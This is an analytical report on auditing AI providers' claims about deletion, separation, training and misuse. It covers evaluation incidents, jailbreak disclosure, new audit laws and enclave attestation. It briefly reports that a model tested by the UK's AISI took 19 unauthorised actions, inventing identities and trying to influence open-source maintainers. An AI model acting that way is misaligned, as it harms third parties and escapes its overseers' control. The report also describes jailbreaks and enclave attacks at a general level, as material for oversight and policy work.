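Preventing the original error did not require deep knowledge of AI. Both companies could have tested whether the internet connection was off before telling a model that it was, and recorded the result. Anthropic acknowledges that either side could have caught the problem. Accountants routinely check that controls work as described, which supports Desai's argument that technical evaluators need people with that training.

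The UK's AISI, a public body, had a similar problem in the same month. It had deliberately given models internet access for a test and then recorded 19 unauthorised actions. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026) reports that in the worst episode Mythos 5 invented identities and tried to influence the maintainers of real open-source software. The attempts failed, and AISI found no resulting harm. OpenAI says AISI noticed unusual data transfers on July 28 and contained the activity within about an hour, while Anthropic's January incident went unnoticed for about seven months. Fast detection is probably the more important safeguard for tests that need internet access to be realistic.

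### Testers nobody invited

Uninvited outsiders sometimes notice problems that official assessors miss. Financial Times reporters questioned Wirecard's accounts well before the auditor EY refused to approve them, and Germany's financial regulator responded to their reporting by filing a criminal complaint against two of them.

People who test AI models without an invitation also take a legal risk. Providers' terms generally forbid attempts to get around safeguards, so a provider can close a researcher's account for testing them. In the United States, unauthorised access to a computer can be a crime. The Justice Department has said since 2022 that it shouldn't charge people for good-faith security research, but a company can still sue. It is also unclear whether persuading a chatbot to give dangerous advice counts as finding a security flaw.

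In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that providers offer researchers two kinds of safe harbour. A legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows agreed rules. A technical one is a promise not to suspend researchers' accounts, or at least to give them an independent appeal. The main objection is that a criminal looking for weapon instructions can send the same prompts as a researcher and claim the same protection. Vetting researchers in advance, for instance through universities, would help providers tell researchers from criminals, but it would favour people with institutional connections over unknown researchers who may be just as good at finding flaws.

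A researcher who finds a jailbreak may have no safe place to report it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, say that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer concrete reporting routes. Both run reward programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but researchers must be accepted in advance and sign a confidentiality agreement. Under Anthropic's programme, participants may not disclose a jailbreak without the company's consent, even after the company has fixed it. A researcher may not be free to warn a competitor whose model has the same weakness.

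Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Barton-Cooper says he emailed SpaceXAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automatic reply. He and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits contributes to such silence, because a written record of a known flaw could help someone prove negligence.

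Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 is much more open. Anyone can submit a finding without a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected providers, and publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic pays nothing for these reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the openness to outside pressure, because Anthropic set up the programme after the US government reportedly suspended access to the model over its cyber capabilities.

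They want every provider to accept reports all year, publish how it grades them, and let researchers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. Later, an independent clearinghouse would receive each report, judge how severe the flaw is, warn all affected providers and governments at once, and publish statistics on how long fixes take. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has done much the same for ordinary software flaws since 1988.

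Google objects that jailbreaks don't suit this kind of programme because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. It prefers users to report bad answers through its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. They also tried Google's reporting tools and found that they could report a single bad answer but had no way to describe a method. Google is right that a model's behaviour is harder to repair than a line of faulty code. That is a reason for a longer secrecy period, but researchers still need somewhere to send the report.

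A clearinghouse would hold a collection of working jailbreaks that criminals and spies would want to steal. Under the proposal, participating providers would also fund the rewards, so the clearinghouse would depend partly on the companies whose flaws it grades. Gleave has an interest too, because he runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and governments and might get work from such a body. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC, but providers can still choose whether to respond.

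## What assessments do laws and agreements now require?

Most of the assessments described so far happened because a provider agreed to them or couldn't prevent them. Governments are now starting to require some assessments. The European Union can already examine leading AI models itself, and Illinois will require outside audits from 2028. Other American measures either rely on what companies disclose or are still promises or bills.

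The American laws apply to developers of "frontier" models and focus on catastrophic risk. California's law and a proposed federal one define frontier models as those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and catastrophic risk as a serious risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

### Illinois: audits from 2028

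Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the third state law of its kind and the first to require a yearly independent audit. The act applies to frontier developers that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

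Each of these companies must publish a frontier AI framework. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* defines this as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists the subjects the framework must cover, including risk assessment, cybersecurity, outside evaluations and the company's internal use of its models.

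The audit checks whether the company complies with a framework that it wrote itself. SOC 2 has the same problem, because management chooses the controls. If a company commits to attacking every new model with 1,500 jailbreaks, an auditor can check whether it did so, but almost any company will meet a commitment to "appropriate testing".

The act also sets rules for the auditor's access and for publication. Hoodline's *Illinois Puts Big AI on the Hot Seat* (2026) reports that companies must publish a redacted version of the audit report, send copies to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, and keep the full version for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) both give January 1, 2028 as the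 start of the audits. Hoodline gives January 2027, which seems to be a mistake, though some other duties do start that year.

Only the attorney general can enforce the act, so a customer can't use it to sue a company over a bad audit. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the delay until 2028 gives the AI safety community time to build the necessary expertise. About a year of that time remains.

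### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and uses the same $500 million threshold. Large developers must publish a framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that states the extent to which they used outside evaluators. A developer that used none need only disclose that. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including for failing to follow the framework or making materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

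New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and, as amended, closely follows California's SB 53. The biggest practical difference is the deadline for developers to report serious safety incidents, which is 72 hours in New York, as in Illinois, and 15 days in California. Neither the New York nor the California law requires an independent audit, though advocates pushed for one in both states, according to MultiState.

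*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a November Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence about AI risks before deciding on further rules. The law relies on companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies verify their claims. The report argues that the state's early choices will shape its approach for years. These include which companies the law covers, how detailed their frameworks must be, and how officials sort incident reports by urgency.

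The report also says that California needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. These recommendations refer politely to the law's main weakness, which is that officials receive company documents, incident reports and perhaps tips from employees, but SB 53 does not provide for anyone to go into the company and check them. Several contributors have since taken jobs with interested parties, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the California emergency office that receives the incident reports. This may make them more inclined to build on SB 53 than to replace it, although the gaps they identify are real.

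Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more laws on September 9, 2026, which regulate the assessors. SB 813 requires California's Government Operations Agency to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" by January 1, 2028. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical expertise and is free from the assessed company's control. The company may pay the assessor at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result.

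SB 813 doesn't require any developer to hire one of these organisations. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an earlier version offered developers an incentive to do so. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. Developers therefore have less reason to seek an assessment, but a lenient assessment would also protect them less.

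The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From January 1, 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" audit without registering. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a covered audit examines the controls for an AI system that are "necessary for compliance with state law". This definition extends beyond catastrophic risk, so it could include an audit of whether a chatbot's controls comply with California's privacy law. The law doesn't give the auditor a right to enter the company, but the audit report must describe any material gaps in the evidence or access the auditor received.

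Under AB 1405's independence rules, an auditor can't judge a system it helped design. A 12-month ban also applies, so an engineer who ran a provider's deletion system in June can't help audit it in December. But the auditor's employees can take jobs at the provider as soon as their part in the audit ends. An earlier version of the bill would have made them wait a year.

The audit report goes to the audited company, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it. The register will list each auditor's name, methods and certifications, but auditors can register without an examination. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's rules automatically meet the law's standards on independence and competence, even if they lack the skills to find a jailbreak.

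The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes the two laws as creating a state licensing process, but "licensing" seems too strong for a register with no entrance test and a voluntary designation. The coalition campaigns for third-party audits and testified for stronger standards at state hearings. Its third state is Virginia, where HB 797 only requires a legislative commission to study licensing and recommend a bill.

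### The European Union

The EU AI Act applies more widely. Since August 2025, it has required companies releasing new general-purpose models in the EU to prepare technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's template for the summary includes a question about whether the provider trained on users' prompts. The answer is directly relevant to a promise not to train on chats, but no outsider has to confirm it before the provider publishes it.

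The act sets stricter duties for models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold, falls into this group. Providers must test these models, including by attacking them, and must reduce the risks and report serious incidents. They must also protect the models and the hardware they run on from cyberattack. The act itself lets providers do the testing without outsiders.

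A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 goes further, and signing it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the act. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter commits signatories to protect unreleased model weights from outside thieves and insiders, and to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models.

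A signatory can skip the outside testing if its model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe, or if the signatory searched for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. The second exception could matter a lot, because qualified evaluators are scarce. Signatories also agree to let some outside researchers test models after release, and not to retaliate against researchers who follow the code's rules. This resembles the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed. Detailed results go to the Commission's AI Office, while the public gets summaries only where these would help assess or reduce systemic risks.

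The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, and it can evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, using the developer interface or the source code. If the evaluation turns out badly, it can require the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

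It isn't clear whether the Commission has used any of these powers yet. The Commission doesn't have to announce a request for documents, and a case that began in August would probably not have led to a fine by December.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

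A signatory could therefore choose a lenient auditor, limit what the auditor sees and keep a bad report private without breaking the law. The promise may still have some effect, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers. If a company falsely advertised an outside audit, the Commission could act against it for the false advertisement rather than for failing to commission the audit.

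### The proposed FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American plan is a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends on January 3, 2027. The bill matters even if it fails, because it addresses problems the state laws don't resolve.

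The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets two thresholds, both measured over three years. A "large" developer has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" one has more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion. A start-up that spends heavily before it earns much could therefore fall under the federal bill but not the Illinois act.

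Large developers would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own framework. The auditor would have access to all the records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the audit, though the company could require the auditor to work on its premises and could restrict note-taking. Neither side could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee couldn't depend on the result. The company would have to publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days.

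Very large developers would also need a licensed assessor to judge whether their precautions are adequate, at least every six months. This would catch the company that faithfully follows a weak framework. The process would work as follows:

1. The assessor sends its report to the Commerce Department and the company at the same time, so the company can't edit it first. The report must describe any material limits on the assessor's access.
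2. Within 14 days, the company describes what it has done or will do about the recommendations.
3. Within another seven days, the assessor judges whether that is enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company sends the assessor's opinion and other documents to the department, and publishes a redacted report.

Under the bill, officials could challenge excessive redactions and order another assessment to check the first. If the assessor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. For less urgent problems, the company would have to respond to the assessor's recommendations, but the rules on when it must carry them out would be set by later regulations.

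The standard for "adequate" precautions is the bill's weakest part. It is met if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $100 billion in benefits but might cause a $1 trillion disaster. It passes if the chance of disaster is 1%, an expected loss of $10 billion, but fails if the chance is 20%, an expected loss of $200 billion. Nobody can currently estimate such a probability with much confidence, and an optimistic forecast of the benefits would make any model easier to approve.

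Assessors would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry, which could be difficult for a firm like Irregular that works for several leading providers. They could lose their licence if a model they had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless they had reported the problem and recommended a sufficient fix, which would give them a good reason to report problems. But victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed assessor only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, and would need unusually strong evidence. That protection might bring more firms into a small market, but it would remove much of the legal pressure to be careful.

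The bill began as part of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the broader draft could override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. If Congress passed that draft without a working federal audit system, companies could stop being subject to the Illinois audits before any others replaced them.

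### How the instruments compare

| Instrument and status | Who is covered | What is assessed | Assessor's access | Independence | What is published | After a bad finding | Ordinary data protection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315: binding, audits from 2028 | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Yearly compliance | Rules set by the act | Independent third party | Redacted report | Attorney general can enforce the act | No |
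| California SB 53: binding | Mainly frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | No outside audit | None required | None required | Framework and model reports | Fines of up to $1 million per violation | No |
| California SB 813: binding on the state agency, criteria due by 2028 | Assessors that apply | Their expertise and independence | No right of access to providers | Free of the client's control; no fee tied to results | Criteria for assessors | Loss of designation for unfit assessors | Possibly |
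| California AB 1405: binding from 2029 | Auditors of compliance with state law | Controls for AI systems | No right of access; gaps must be reported | No conflicting interests or auditing one's own work | Auditors' details, not their findings | Report goes to the company | Yes, where state law requires the controls |
| New York RAISE Act: binding from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | No outside audit | None required | None required | Framework and model reports | Attorney general can seek fines | No |
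| EU AI Act: binding | Providers of general-purpose models | Systemic risks, by the provider or the Commission | Developer interface or source code, for the Commission | Commission can appoint independent experts | Training-data summary | Restriction, recall or fines | Only slightly |
| EU code of practice: voluntary | Signatories | Systemic risks and model security | Enough for the evaluation | Outside evaluators, with two exceptions | Some summaries | Commission can use its powers under the act | Only slightly |
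| White House accord: promised | Six companies | Internal controls | Up to the company | External auditor | No legal duty | No legal penalty | Unclear |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers: proposed | Over $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending | Yearly compliance | Necessary records, staff and systems | No shared financial interest | Summary and redacted report | Fines of up to $1 million a day | No |
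| FRONTIER Act, very large developers: proposed | Over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending | Adequacy, every six months | Necessary records, staff and systems | Licensed and independent of the industry | Summary and redacted report | Required response; suspension if the danger is imminent | No |

The biggest gap for ordinary users is data protection. A provider could comply with all three state frontier laws while keeping every chat that its customers had deleted. The federal bill would treat the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident. It would probably also cover the Hugging Face attack, because its definition includes loss of control of a model. DeepSeek's exposed database of chats would not count, because it involved neither the theft of weights nor loss of control. Users would have to rely on privacy law, which the Italian and Korean regulators used against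 DeepSeek. California's privacy rules will also require many large businesses to have yearly cybersecurity audits, but the auditor can be an employee. The first reports are due in April 2028.

The thresholds also leave out some well-known models. Outside estimates put the training of DeepSeek's R1 at a few times 10²⁴ calculations, well below both the American threshold and the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Size is a reasonable guide to which models could help build a weapon but a poor guide to which companies leave databases open. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three state laws create a de facto national standard because developers release the same models everywhere. This seems right for the leading developers' public safety reports, but it doesn't help people who use smaller providers.

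The first Illinois audits can begin on the day California's criteria for assessors are due, a year before California's register has to open. Illinois companies and their auditors will therefore have to work out what a good frontier audit looks like without the criteria or the register. Even if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act this month, its compliance audits wouldn't be due until December 2027. Its six-monthly assessments would start later still, because very large developers would have at least a year after the government licensed the first assessor able to do them.

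## What would a credible assurance regime need?

The new laws leave most of the hypothetical provider's promise unchecked. A regime that checked it would need different evidence for each of the four claims (on deletion, separation, training and misuse), and each conclusion would go out of date for different reasons.

The provider first has to make the claims precise enough that a test could show them to be false. For example, "our model resists misuse" could become "five experts who attack the deployed system for four weeks will not find a universal jailbreak for biological weapons". The table assumes that the provider has restated all four claims in this way.

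| Claim | Evidence that would justify belief | Access needed | Renewal | What cancels the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes chats after 30 days | A full list of places where chats go; searches of each for planted chats older than 30 days | Storage, backups, logs, contractors, engineers | Automatic daily check; full audit every year | A new store or contractor, a court order to keep data, a planted chat that survives |
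| Keeps chats from other customers | Review of the code that divides accounts; break-in attempts between test accounts, including under heavy load; records of past leaks | Code, test accounts, incident records | After any major change to accounts or storage; full audit every year | A leak between accounts, a new sharing or memory feature |
| Doesn't train on chats | Records tracing training data to its source; proof that training systems can't read chats; tests for planted codes | Training data and code, computing records, token probabilities | Every training run | A run or dataset that nobody can explain, a change of policy |
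| Resists misuse | Adaptive attacks on the deployed system, with filters on and off; the grader's error rates | Developer interface with filters the auditor can switch off, monitoring records | Every new model or change to safeguards | A jailbreak that beats the agreed limit, new tools, a looser filter |

No standard sets these renewal periods, which follow a principle from Brundage and colleagues that auditors should examine each part of a company as often as it changes. For the training claim, records matter more than tests of the model, because a membership test would miss most chats. The auditor must also account for the provider's computing power, since a provider could otherwise show clean records for one training run and leave out another.

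### The deletion claim in full

"Chat" has to cover the messages on the screen, uploaded files, voice recordings and anything the system derives from them, such as a summary the chatbot saves as a memory. The provider should also list its exceptions, such as court orders and abuse investigations, and state how many chats it holds under each.

The auditor then needs to know every place where chats go. The provider will supply a list, which she can check by following a chat through the code, comparing the list with storage bills and contracts, and asking engineers where they look when something breaks. Suppose the provider lists 12 stores and an engineer mentions a debugging log that isn't among them. The auditor adds the log to the list and reports its omission as a finding, because it suggests the provider doesn't know where its users' data ends up.

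Next, the auditor opens ordinary-looking accounts and sends 700 chats, each with a different random code. On the fifth day she searches all 13 stores for 100 of the codes. If she can't find them in a store that should hold them, perhaps because it compresses text, finding nothing there later won't show that the chats were deleted. On the thirty-first day she searches for the other 600, which she sent from separate accounts. If a store contains none of them, the rule of three puts the share of similar chats that survive there below about 0.5%.

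The provider must not learn the codes early, or it could delete only the chats that contain them. It should therefore freeze a copy of each data store before the auditor reveals the codes, and destroy the copy after the search. The auditor's search program can report only the matches, so that she doesn't read strangers' chats.

Backups are the main difficulty with a claim that chats are deleted within 30 days. If the main database keeps a chat until day 30, a backup from day 29 also contains it, and the claim is false unless that backup is deleted within a day. The provider could erase chats from the database on day 20 and keep backups for ten days. It could also encrypt each chat with its own key and destroy the key on day 30, which leaves only unreadable copies. The auditor would then have to examine where the keys are stored, including any backups of them.

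An employee may still have copied a chat to a laptop. Logs of who exported data would help detect such copies, and Brundage and colleagues suggest rewards for whistleblowers. The auditor could report that she found no overdue chats in 13 stores, but she could not conclude that none exist anywhere.

After the audit, a program could plant ten chats a day and raise an alarm if it can still find any of them 30 days after planting. If the provider's deletion program stopped, the alarm would come within about a day. If the deletion program began to miss 1% of chats, the chance of an alarm within 30 days would be 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

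### What hardware attestation proves

Searching storage is slow and intrusive. Some providers now use hardware that lets a user's own device check part of the promise. A trusted execution environment (TEE), or secure enclave, is a protected area of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts, so that even the machine's owner can't normally see what the software inside is processing. Engineers call this confidential computing. Hardware attestation, which has nothing to do with an accountant's attestation report, is the chip's signed statement of which software it loaded. A careful version works like this:

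1. The provider publishes the software that will handle prompts, along with its fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software.
2. When the server starts, the hardware computes the fingerprint of the software it loads.
3. The user's app sends a random number. The hardware returns a certificate containing the fingerprint, the random number and the encryption key for this connection, signed with a secret key that should never leave the chip.
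4. The app checks the signature against the chip maker's records and the fingerprint against the published one. It also checks that the chip's own software is up to date.
5. If everything matches, the app encrypts the prompt so that only the software in the enclave can read it.

The certificate shows that a genuine chip loaded a particular program and that the encrypted connection ends there, but not that the program is free of flaws or even that it deletes anything. To establish that, someone has to read the code, and the code has to match the fingerprint of the loaded program.

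A public log of program fingerprints makes it harder for a provider to show auditors one program and run another for a particular user. But a fingerprint alone doesn't reveal what a program does. To check that, outsiders need the program itself, and ideally its source code and a way to rebuild exactly the same program from it.

Meta's system for running AI features on private WhatsApp messages shows how a valid certificate can mislead. Meta hired the security firm Trail of Bits to audit the system before launch, and the firm found 28 issues, eight of them serious. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (Trail of Bits, 2026) explains that the system loaded some settings after the hardware had computed the fingerprint. A malicious employee could have used those settings to add code that copied every message, and the certificate would still have looked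 valid. The certificates also contained no fresh random number, so an attacker who broke into one enclave could have reused its certificate indefinitely on a fake server.

Meta fixed 16 of the issues before launch, partly fixed four, and left eight minor ones open. This is a good outcome, but users couldn't have found the serious flaws by checking certificates.

Physical attacks are harder to fix. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes TEE.fail, in which an attacker puts a cheap device between a memory chip and its slot and also takes over the machine's operating system. According to SecurityWeek, the attacker can extract the keys that sign certificates and then run AI software without any protection while appearing to use an enclave. Few criminals can get into a data centre, but the company that owns the servers can, and users hoped the hardware would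 keep that company out too.

Enclaves help most with the deletion and training claims. If the software never saves a prompt, no copy remains to delete or train on. Enclaves do much less for a chatbot that saves old conversations for its users. They can also weaken the misuse claim, because a provider that can't read chats will find it harder to notice and investigate abuse.

### Which providers use it

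Apple built its Private Cloud Compute system around enclave-like protections in 2024 and extended it to Google's data centres in 2026. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises to publish all the software for inspection and give researchers access to live machines. Certificates for parts that could leak user data must rest on hardware from at least two independent vendors, which should make a single stolen key less useful. These are Apple's own statements, and it said it would phase in the full protections over a summer preview.

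Google's Private AI Compute gave outsiders less to check when it appeared in 2025. Google published fingerprints of its software but had not yet let outside experts inspect the certificates, though it planned to. It hired the security firm NCC Group, which spent 100 person-days on the project. The firm's report, *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), concludes that users are well protected from a rogue employee, but that Google could still expose their data if it decided to "as a whole organization". A central Google system checks the servers' certificates on behalf of users' phones, so users have to trust Google to check its own servers.

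In the report, NCC Group also set a good example by stating that it did not examine the phone apps or the AMD-based platform underneath the enclaves. Its finding that Google's servers avoid writing user data to disk is useful evidence of deletion, but doesn't cover any copy an app keeps on the phone.

OpenAI began testing enclaves with a small group of business customers in November 2026. 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site Phoenix, says that OpenAI also offers automated abuse checks that don't show customers' content to its staff. That could reduce the conflict between privacy and monitoring if the checks work well. Anthropic instead has business customers store their data in their own cloud accounts under their own keys, so they can delete it themselves.

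Smaller companies have sold enclave-based services for longer, with mixed results. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a test in which security researcher HD Moore sent fake secrets to AI providers and watched for attempts to use them. This black-box test can catch some leaks that no traffic study would reveal, but only if the thief uses the secret. OpenRouter, a service that passes prompts to many providers, then disconnected three of them, apparently including Phala, which runs only enclave-based services. The breached Phala server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the enclave's protection.

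In the same month, an attacker ran malicious code at another enclave provider, NEAR AI. The hardware worked, but a program inside the enclave had a control route with no password, and a second bug let the attacker reach it. Miller also describes a flaw in Venice, a service built on similar technology, that would have let an insider read the model's answers. Four volunteer reviews, including his own, had missed it. Publishing code makes outside checks possible but doesn't guarantee that reviewers will find the flaws.

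### Audits inside an enclave

The same hardware can help when a provider won't hand over its model and an auditor won't hand over the test questions. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose a three-step method:

1. The provider can first prepare a smaller version of the model inside an enclave, which certifies that it came from the original.
2. The provider and the auditor each send encrypted material to an enclave: the model from one, and the test program and questions from the other. The enclave runs the test and publishes the score in a public log, with a certificate that ties it to the fingerprints of the model and the test.
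3. When a customer later uses the model in an enclave, the customer receives a certificate showing that the model that answered is the one with that score.

This would solve the problem of a provider submitting one model for testing and selling another, but it wouldn't ensure that the test is good. An enclave would certify a 0% attack success rate even if the test consisted of 50 weak attacks, and a certificate for the model alone doesn't cover filters that run elsewhere.

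The prototype was also slow. The researchers ran 500 prompts from each of three tests on a small Llama model, compressed to fit. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics processor. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the graphics processor's $0.12. The paper's headline figure for the method is a cost ratio of 21.7, but that figure compares an ordinary CPU, not the enclave, with the graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect newer hardware to reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

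A compressed model can also perform differently from the original. The compressed version scored 51.4% on a knowledge test, while the full one scored 58.9%. A certificate that the compressed model came from the full one doesn't establish that they resist jailbreaks equally well. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK's AISI have tried confidential evaluations on newer hardware, but only with small models that weren't in commercial use.

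### Conclusions that expire

An audit conclusion should be valid only while the facts behind it hold. The auditor would list the conditions each conclusion depends on, such as the model version, the filter settings and the 13 stores. A program would check for changes and mark the conclusion as suspended until somebody had reviewed it. If an audit certificate for OpenAI's 30-day deletion had been in force in May 2025, it should have lapsed for the affected users on the day the company began to preserve their chats.

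Brundage and colleagues suggest examining things that change slowly, such as governance and incident response, once or twice a year. A new model, a large training run or an incident would trigger its own review, and software would continuously monitor the developer interface. They also propose a public tracker listing each company's auditor and the auditor's latest conclusions.

It is hard to decide which changes to a model should suspend its certificate. Providers make small changes constantly, and if each one led to a suspension, customers would soon ignore suspensions. Running a fixed set of harmless and harmful prompts every day could help show whether the model's behaviour has shifted. This would miss a change that affects only prompts outside the set, so the provider should also have to report changes to safeguards before making them.

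### What a report must contain

Brundage and colleagues want every report to state its scope and exclusions, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. For the claims in the table, readers also need:

- the exact systems, versions and dates;
- the methods, including the number of attempts and the grader's error rates;
- every test that the system failed, and every test that the auditor couldn't complete;
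- any access the provider refused, and anything it redacted;
- who paid, and who chose the auditor;
- the conditions under which the conclusion expires.

The auditor should write down the pass mark before testing. Otherwise the auditor may be tempted to decide afterwards that three surviving chats out of 600 are acceptable. Brundage and colleagues say that if a provider refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors do.

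A hospital could act on a short summary of the deletion claim, even if it looked less impressive than a badge. The summary might read: "From March to August, we found no chats older than 30 days in 13 data stores, except 212 held under court orders. We did not examine the provider's payment contractor. We have moderate confidence in this conclusion, which lapses if the provider adds a data store."

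### Making findings matter

The NEAR AI attack shows what can happen when nobody has to act on a finding. According to Miller, the app company teemoon had been publishing reviews of NEAR's software and noted in August that the control routes required no password. In September it noted that only one program separated those routes from the outside world, and the attacker got in that November.

A credible regime needs deadlines for fixing problems, with shorter ones for more dangerous problems. A provider might have a day to close an exposed database and a month to fix a backup that keeps chats too long. The auditor should repeat the failed test before anyone marks the problem as solved, and the public summary should show which deadlines the provider missed.

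Release conditions work best for problems that are easy to fix before launch but hard to fix afterwards. Meta's repairs to the WhatsApp system are an encouraging example, though Meta set the release condition itself. A stronger rule would stop a provider from releasing a model until the auditor confirms that the provider has fixed the serious problems found in the audit, with an appeal to a third party if the two disagree.

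Big customers can impose consequences without a new law. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits when they buy AI for areas such as health and defence. A hospital's contract could let it leave without penalty if the provider's deletion certificate lapses for more than 30 days. This gives providers a reason to keep the certificate current, but it doesn't affect companies that don't sell to such customers.

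Insurers could charge more, or refuse cover, when a provider ignores an audit finding. Some are now trying to exclude AI-related harm from ordinary policies, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle quickly what those policies cover. A company that wrongly believes it is insured against such harm has less reason to pay for an audit.

Liability needs the most care because some proposals would protect audited developers from lawsuits. Broad protection in exchange for a shallow audit would leave victims worse off. Brundage and colleagues think the case for protection is strongest when a user deliberately misuses a model in a way that best practice couldn't have prevented. A provider that knew about a failed deletion test and did nothing should get no protection.

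### Objections

Cost is a problem for small developers. An AAL-1 audit at $300,000 would take 15% of the revenue of a start-up that earns $2 million a year. The regime could scale the work to the sensitivity of the data and the power of the model, so a company that builds an app on somebody else's audited model would mainly have to prove its claims about data. Shared tools can also help. The small company behind a journal app rents enclaves from Microsoft, and *confidential processing*, by its developers jer and extro (2026), explains that the app checks the hardware's certificates before sending anything. They have also published a list of known gaps. But Phala specialised in this technology and still left a server unprotected. Lighter audits for small providers would mean weaker protection for their users, and a small company can hold a million people's chats.

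Wider access also increases the risk that secrets will leak, though less so if the auditor's program runs on the provider's own machines. Enclaves give both sides further protection, but they can fail too. Schnabl and colleagues point out that running an audit on several brands of hardware makes the result more trustworthy but increases the risk of a leak, because breaking one enclave is enough to expose the secrets. To protect the weights of the most capable models, it may sometimes be right to accept a less certain audit.

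Any list of requirements can also turn into box-ticking. A provider that knows the auditor will plant 700 chats has a reason to learn to recognize them. The best remedy is to set a fixed goal and let the auditor choose and vary the methods, with a second auditor repeating some of the work. Brundage and colleagues admit, however, that flexible standards make it easier for companies to shop for a friendly opinion. Repeat audits would limit such shopping only if somebody other than the provider chose the second auditor.

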